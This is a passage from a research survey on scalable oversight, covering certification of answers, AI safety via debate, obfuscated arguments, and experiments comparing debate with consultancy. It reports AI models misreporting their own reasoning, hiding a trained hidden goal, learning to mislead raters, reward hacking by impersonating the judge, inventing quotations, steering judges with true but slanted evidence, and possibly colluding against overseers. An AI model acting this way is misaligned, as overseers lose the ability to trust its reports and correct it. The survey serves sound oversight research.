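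A fairer measure of the tax would count only the correct answers that the checker accepts, with the rate at which it accepts wrong answers held fixed. If the solver is right 57% of the time and the checker accepts 80% of the correct translations, only about 46% of the problems end with a correct answer that the checker accepts. Some of the tax may therefore remain as correct answers that the checker doesn't accept.

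The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven because its prover had to write a final solution without working on the problem first, while the translator received a finished solution. Kim and Lee say the lack of preliminary work could be another main cause of the prover's low score. An ordinary prover with private working space might lose much less accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two models.

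### Certifying an answer without revealing the process

The translator was prompted to give the same reasoning as the solver, but its reward depended only on the answer and the verifier's score. It could therefore replace the solver's method with a neater proof without losing any reward. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues likewise define legibility by whether a reader can verify a solution, regardless of how the prover reasoned.

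Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of how checking an answer differs from understanding how the model reached it. Researchers examined the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1. That explanation proves that the answer is 95, but it is a false account of how the model calculated it, so it is the wrong method to study for predicting which sums the model would get wrong.

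Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this kind of checking "verifiability without transparency". One of their examples is Freivalds' test, which can check a model's output C for the product of two matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. A wrong C passes one test with a probability of at most 1/2, and ten independent tests with a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. These limits hold regardless of the model's method or motive.

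But people make mistakes when checking claims. If a person does each test correctly 95% of the time and rejects a claim when any test fails, the chance that a true claim survives ten tests could be as low as about 60%. Adding tests catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

Certification works best for mathematical proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results found by an AI model. For each result, the company released a manuscript, a machine-checkable proof in the formal language Lean, and a separate narration of the model's thinking, whose accuracy has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

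The program doesn't need a readable proof, so people only have to check that the statement and its definitions express the intended question. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured 20.6 megabytes of proof in this release and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. People therefore need to be able to read less than 0.3% of the material, and the search for a proof can use any method, however strange. Reading the statements still takes expertise, because they introduce 218 definitions of their own instead of using the standard library's.

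The checker's rules must also exclude shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled. The audit rejected 19 of them because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept the result without proof. OpenAI's ten proofs contain no such gaps.

A mathematician who wants to understand a proof needs more than a certificate that it is correct. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on one of the ten problems. Yuen expected to be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he could not see why anyone would have tried the proof's approach, and he found the model's narration "opaque".

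Certification is also a poor way to detect intent, because a model can choose among many outputs that all pass the check. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for under $500, and 32 flights qualify. A receipt proves that the price is within the limit, but the agent still had 5 bits of choice, which it could have used to favour an airline that pays its developer. Even if it did, the reasons it gave could all be true. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that logically correct steps can have nothing to do with what led to a conclusion, as when someone has an ulterior motive.

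The user could close this gap by asking for the cheapest flight and checking for that instead. A certificate is sufficient when every output that passes is acceptable, as with any valid proof of the intended theorem. But users can only specify the requirements they think of, and a model that passes every check may behave differently where nobody checks. To predict that behavior, an overseer needs evidence about the model's goals. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and the model tended not to reveal it when asked. Researchers found signs of the goal in the network's internal activity.

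The solver's original reasoning may contain such evidence, so an overseer should read it as well as the translation. Using a separate translator helps because it avoids the kind of pressure on the reasoning that might teach a model to hide its intent, a risk Kirchner and colleagues also warned about. But it doesn't keep the reasoning readable. Kim and Lee's solver still wrote clearly in the example they printed, but they had trained it only for correct answers, and when Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover that way, its solutions became unintelligible.

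## Why can every line of a debate be readable and the whole still mislead?

A prover-verifier game works only if the weaker reader can check the whole answer. Some answers are too long for that, such as a 300-page contract or a large change to a program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue about the answer while a person judges. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to examine the points they disagree on.

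### The rules of the game

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, and their answers may match. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who said the most useful true things. Training rewards each debater for winning. After training, people can use the model's answers without running a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

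All the possible points and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both sides always choose their best move, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

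### How much a limited judge could settle

Their main theoretical result concerns an idealized judge, a program H whose running time grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win on question q if

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

Alice has a first statement x₁ that lets her answer any reply from Bob with a second statement, and so on until the judge accepts. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

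A debate can narrow a huge question to one that a judge can check. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If Alice claims there are 78,500, she must state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test whether that one number is prime. With 200 rounds, the same method would cover all numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, far too many to go through one by one.

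The judge can also skip most of what the debaters write. In a protocol from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a calculation and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For a calculation with s operations, this takes

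log₂ s + 3 bits

or 23 bits for about a million operations. But Bob has to find the faulty operation. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues present theirs only as an analogy for debates between real models.

### What has to pass through readable statements

Debate does not restrict the models' internal reasoning, the design of their networks, or how strongly they are trained to win. But the judge sees only short statements that a person can follow, so a debater with the right answer may still lose if it can't express its reasons this way.

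Irving and colleagues acknowledged that a model might need extra capacity to argue for an answer as well as find it. They hoped the loss would be small, since looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. They also suggested that people may not want to act on answers that nobody can explain. Keeping statements short is partly a safety measure. A very capable model might manipulate a person through text, but probably not in one sentence, and if it needs several, its opponent can expose the attempt.

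The judge does not have to understand every word. Suppose the debaters agree that one mathematical object is the left adjoint of another, that the other object is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge can then conclude that the first object is unique without knowing what a left adjoint is. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could do this reliably in a long debate. (The next section covers experiments with judges.)

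### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. Some dishonest debaters made arguments in which every claim was correct but the overall implication was misleading. Their opponents had to pick one claim to dispute, and none was false. The researchers solved this by adding a question to each round about which answer the claims supported, so that an opponent could dispute the implication.

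Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. If the debater is a model, a developer can save a copy of it when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has no record of the rest of the debate.

An obfuscated argument contains a mistake that neither the debaters nor the judge can find. Barnes and Christiano found no solution to this problem. Their simplest illustration uses a large number, the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but neither debater can find them. Alice claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows one of these claims is false but not which. If Alice keeps splitting the range, Bob has to choose the part that contains a factor every time. For a 2,048-bit number made from two primes of similar size, about a thousand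 correct choices would reveal a factor, so choosing correctly every time is as hard as factoring the number.

A judge might well suspect this argument. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about the physics problems, where they could not tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible steps, exactly one is false and nobody knows which. Suppose also that settling a single step takes a day. (If the steps were quick to check, Bob could go through them all.) One random check finds the flaw one time in 1,000, and the judge would need 500 checks for an even chance. If the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, then after 100 successful checks,

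P(sound) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 52.6%

A hundred days of work have barely changed the judge's opinion.

Bob can't point to the flaw because he doesn't know where it is. All he can honestly say about any step is that it has a 99.9% chance of being true, which sounds like agreement. If the judge responds by distrusting every long argument, sound ones will fail too. A dishonest opponent can claim there must be a mistake somewhere in a sound 1,000-step argument, just as Bob does about the flawed one. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and checks of individual steps almost always succeed.

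Bob can know that Alice's conclusion is false and still not find the mistake in her argument, because experts often reach answers through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend in steps a layperson can check. Alice's readable argument may have little in common with the way Bob knows the answer, in which case his knowledge doesn't help him locate the error. He may sense from having solved many similar problems that her approach is wrong, but he can't turn that into a statement the judge can verify. Requiring readable arguments makes them longer and can also take away the expert's best means of checking them.

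The PSPACE result avoids this problem by assuming that Bob has enough computing power to find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search it for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her entire argument. Bob then accepts it or names a faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs to do work roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. In the 1,000-step example, Bob would go through every step, predict what a person would say about it and point the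 judge to the false one.

This simple version assumes that people always answer a given question the same way. When answers vary, individually reasonable lines can add up to a misleading whole. Suppose an argument involves 20 coin flips and Alice reports heads each time. No single flip looks suspicious, but the chance of the whole sequence is less than one in a million. Irving and colleagues had described this weakness without solving it. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states the probability p of a "yes" at each step, and each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome is "yes" if

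(z_A + z_B) mod 1 ≤ p

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part of the sum. Neither debater sees the other's number in advance, so neither can steer the outcome as long as the other chooses at random.

The judge then only has to settle whether a disputed probability is right. For example, Alice might review research on caffeine and learning and leave out one study, estimating that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes that estimate, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

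The guarantee requires that small errors don't affect the final answer too much. If every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the argument's length. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step even when K is 1. A practical version would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

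The more basic limitation is that Alice must write out everything in a form that a person could check, given enough time. For a change to a large program, she would have to document why every piece of the code works. Requiring this means giving up the original hope of settling an enormous argument by exploring a small part of it.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to breaking claims into smaller ones but no longer ask Bob to find the false one. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small opening reward if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's probability. Each round then has four steps:

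1. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice gains if these estimates imply a different probability from Bob's earlier one and she predicted the direction of the difference. She loses if she got the direction wrong.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

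In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice presents all 1,000 steps of the flawed argument at once. Bob estimates that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is false, with every step equally likely to be the one. His estimates are consistent, although he gives each individual step a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step at random and bets that Bob's figure is too low, then before any scaling of the rewards she can expect to gain

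0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

She can't profit from a flaw that she can't find either.

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and Alice knows it. Bob can give the same estimates. Alice can choose any step and show that it is true, but she gains only 0.001, because Bob's estimate was off by only that much. The protocol therefore can't reward her properly for a true argument that depends on every step.

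Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a condition called stability. Consider any estimate that gets each subclaim wrong with a probability of at most ε. The way Alice splits the claim is ρ-stable if, for every such estimate,

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρε

In the 1,000-step argument, Bob's estimate has an ε of 0.001 but makes the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 1,000. ρ is much smaller for a claim that most of 900 studies support a drug, when 600 of them do. Bob would have to overturn 150 of those 600 to remove the majority. If each is equally likely to be among the 150, then ε is 1/4 and ρ is 4. Bob can't cast serious doubt on this conclusion without seriously underestimating individual studies, so an honest Alice can gain by challenging his estimates.

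The reward available grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice who finally exposes an error gains more than she lost earlier. For a debate with d levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and splits the question stably, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to P(Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. He needs only moderately more computation than Alice, and more of it makes the margin η smaller.

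Alice therefore does best by answering correctly whenever she can support her answers with stable arguments. The limit on rewards for dishonest answers holds even when the arguments are unstable, so instability can make Alice lose when she is honest but doesn't help her win on average when she is dishonest.

Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, Bob would need roughly 100,000 debates to find a single flaw if he picked subclaims at random. If ρ is 4, training gets a useful signal after about 1,000 debates (4⁵).

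### Which arguments stay outside the guarantee

A mathematical proof can fail because of one wrong step. If every practical way of splitting such an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, even when both debaters know the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of a question and debate for the rest. This does not solve the problem for arguments that are fragile but informal. For example, a contract can fail because of one misplaced comma, but no program can prove that its wording expresses what the client wants.

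Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find the same difficulty with a single prover. They object that debate assumes equally able models, one of which is truthful, and show that a judge can do without the second model if a few wrong answers wouldn't change the conclusion. For instance, if a false conclusion would require errors in more than 1% of the answers, checking 300 answers at random has about a 95% chance of finding an error. When the conclusion depends on every answer, there is no general way to check it with little effort. An arguer can sometimes make a fragile argument more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but this takes more human time.

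Even for stable arguments, the prover-estimator result has gaps. It concerns average rewards, so Alice can still be wrong on individual questions. It also assumes that she knows the answers to her own subclaims. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a procedure that requires the true answers, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find him. Bob's computation grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion.

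These proofs also treat human judgements as the standard of truth, so they don't account for the checking mistakes that Zhang and colleagues include in their model. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

The protocol therefore stops rewarding obfuscated arguments, but the judge still can't distinguish them from true but fragile ones. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, but it means that debate can't establish some true claims the models could supply.

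### Accurate statements with another aim

A debate can end in the right verdict, with no false statements, and still influence the judge in ways nobody asked for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is while choosing evidence that also suggests its maintenance was neglected, which the judge isn't considering. If 20 true facts are available and any three would be enough, she has 1,140 sets to choose from. Her opponent, Bob, has little reason to object, because the bridge is unsafe whichever set she picks.

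Holland and colleagues prove a related result about the 2023 protocol, which has to tolerate small errors because even honest debaters can't estimate probabilities exactly. A debater can use that tolerance to convey information about an unrelated matter. The amount in each round may be too small for an opponent to challenge, but it adds up over a long debate. Larger distortions convey more but make the debater more likely to lose. This mathematical result measures only what the transcript reveals, and a real judge might not notice the information or be persuaded by it.

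Irving and colleagues had suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that an opponent exposes, even if it is irrelevant to the original question. This would give Bob a reason to object to Alice's choice of evidence. But he would have to convince the judge that a set of true facts was slanted, which is hard because every short argument leaves something out.

The partial remedy from Holland and colleagues lets an opponent challenge a consistent pattern across many rounds as well as a single statement. This leaves a debater less room to pursue a hidden aim, but it doesn't guarantee that the transcript conveys only the stated arguments. Examining more rounds can reveal smaller distortions, but the judge then has to check more of the debate.

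## Do judges who read debates reach better verdicts?

The case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, making debaters more persuasive should help the judge. Otherwise, the added persuasiveness will often lead the judge to the wrong answer.

### One voice or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training models on people's ratings. In both, a person hears from one source that knows more than they do and may be wrong.

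Let a be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts from a consultant, and b the share of wrong ones. Then

judge's accuracy = ½ (a + 1 − b)

consultant's win rate = ½ (a + b)

A consultant who always wins has a = b = 1, so the judge is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In a debate, only one side can win, so making both debaters more persuasive changes the judge's accuracy only if it helps one answer more than the other.

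Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and concerned science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotations, but the two sides together could reveal at most about 1.8% of it per round. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of p after t extra rounds scored

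log₂ p − 0.05t

Going from 85% to 90% is worth about 0.08, so a judge who expected that much from another round should continue.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might find. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a better consultant might do more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy gave similar results, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. Consultancy and the AI debaters joined the study partway through, so the conditions were not perfectly matched.

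### Optimizing for persuasion

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) varied the debaters' persuasiveness directly. The main method was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N arguments and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. With N = 16, this is 4 bits of selection. The questions again came from QuALITY, and the judges could not read the stories.

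| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89%, from an earlier study |

The researchers also held a tournament among 20 versions of four models and gave each version one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The ratings predict results in the same way as in chess:

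P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400))

Debaters generally had higher ratings when defending the right answer. A 200-point advantage means that the right answer wins 76% of the time. This advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, so judges became more accurate. With consultants, judges became less accurate, because selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

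Training can teach a model new tactics, whereas best-of-N only selects from what it already writes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate copies of itself and tested it on 433 QuALITY questions. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training also made consultants more convincing, raising the share of their answers that the judge accepted from 36% to 50%. But in their second speech the consultants mostly repeated quotations from their first, and their tactics worked less well on a judge that was not used in training.

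Ordinary training on human approval shares a weakness with consultancy, even though nobody assigns the model a wrong answer. Raters see only the model's side and often have nothing to check it against. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

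Debate's lead over consultancy may partly reflect how weak consultancy is. As Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out, beating it may only mean that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They propose measuring how much a model gains by defending the truth:

score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

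p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model defends it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model defends that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. If both are 0.9, the difference is zero, and the model has no incentive to be honest.

The researchers tested this on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate rewarded honesty most. Consultancy did worse than the judge's unaided opinion, and a single argument with no conversation did no better than it. The researchers suspect that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. With only a single argument, stronger models gained more from defending the truth, so a model arguing alone doesn't always become more misleading as it becomes more capable.

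Another limitation of the QuALITY experiments is that the judge can't read the story, so a debater can help just by finding the right sentence and quoting it. That differs from helping a judge who already has the evidence to evaluate an argument. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and questions with images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using weaker models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no text the judge couldn't see, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

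### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps judges in some cases and not in others. They used debate to produce reward labels, which are verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" that could later train a stronger model. One model proposed an answer, and a critic commented on it and was free to agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer, so no model had to argue against its own conclusion. The judge saw the problem and the answer in both conditions.

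The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

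| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

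In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it.

The successful debates cut the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the faulty reasoning. Rebuttals added almost nothing, since the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time after reading only the critic's opening statement. The gain for the first pair also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

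The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), by the same researchers, adds a mathematics task and describes the condition instead as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Judges that check criticism may simply be more capable models.

### Training a model to convince the judge

Better labels don't guarantee a better model, because a model in training will search for whatever the judge gets wrong. A critic is supposed to make this harder. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after reading critique c, the two players are looking for

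max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ]

which is the answer that best survives its strongest criticism.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, approximated this game by sampling many answers and critiques and selecting the most successful ones. On ten programming questions, selecting the answers the judge liked best raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge a critique of each answer removed this effect. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three types of task, but there were only 28 questions, and the selection may have been too weak to show a benefit.

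In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) then used full reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the fixed judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to write critiques. If six of eight samples from the judge accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

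Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's own written evaluation shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers, so debate recovered

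(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

This result depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think a model trained by debate will exploit the judge unless something restrains the players. But a short limit also keeps the critic from explaining a subtle error in full, which can make true criticism harder to follow.

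Training did not make the critic honest either. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and sharply limiting how much it could write, the critic invented quotations and errors. With this weaker judge, adding a rebuttal round brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

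In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the critic the known answers to learn from. It readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Even in mathematics, then, knowing that a solution is wrong is not enough to convince the judge.

### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges who already had an opinion. It analysed the answers of 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments. One question was whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or only funded exploratory research into them. Each person chose between two statements, read a three-round exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose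 again. The debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Right at first | Of these, changed to wrong | Wrong at first | Of these, changed to right | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 38 | 4 | 54 | 19 | 53 (57.6%) |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 | 18 | 39 | 16 | 39 (48.8%) |

Consultancy corrected about as large a share of mistaken people as debate did, but it misled 44% of those who had been right, compared with 11% for debate. A lone consultant evidently moved people towards whichever answer it was defending, and adding an opposing debater mostly protected those who were already right.

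The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant (p = 0.028). With so few people, the final nine-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and 57.6% is still a poor score on a question with two options. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, even though consultancy did not improve accuracy. Accuracy improved more when the researchers grouped people's answers in threes and weighted each vote by confidence, rising from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them.

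Results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers assigned the models no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (not quite a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. When they told models to hold a true or false belief about the topic beforehand, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% but barely changed that of several others. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers from their training, so debate had little to add. Khan's model judges, which could not have known the stories' details, had much more to gain from it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people judge debates better than models do.

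### Debaters far stronger than the judge

Few of these experiments test debate in the situation it is meant for. In the QuALITY studies, the debaters' main advantage was that they could read the text. In Google DeepMind's work, the solver started slightly below the judge's level in mathematics and overtook it during training. The exchanges were also short, at most 900 words in Khan's experiments, so they could not contain a 1,000-step argument with one flaw that nobody can find.

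Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to extrapolate to larger differences in ability. They had models of varying strength play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and compared each model's rating in each game with its general ability. In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, stronger models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, stronger models were hardly better as judges either.

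The researchers then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 59% of the time. They considered a gap of 400 rating points between the first overseer and the final model, at which people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. With the best number of steps, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time for the other games, which included finding backdoors in code. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

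Debate was the most promising of the four, but an overseer that fails almost half the time is a weak safeguard. The calculation also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.
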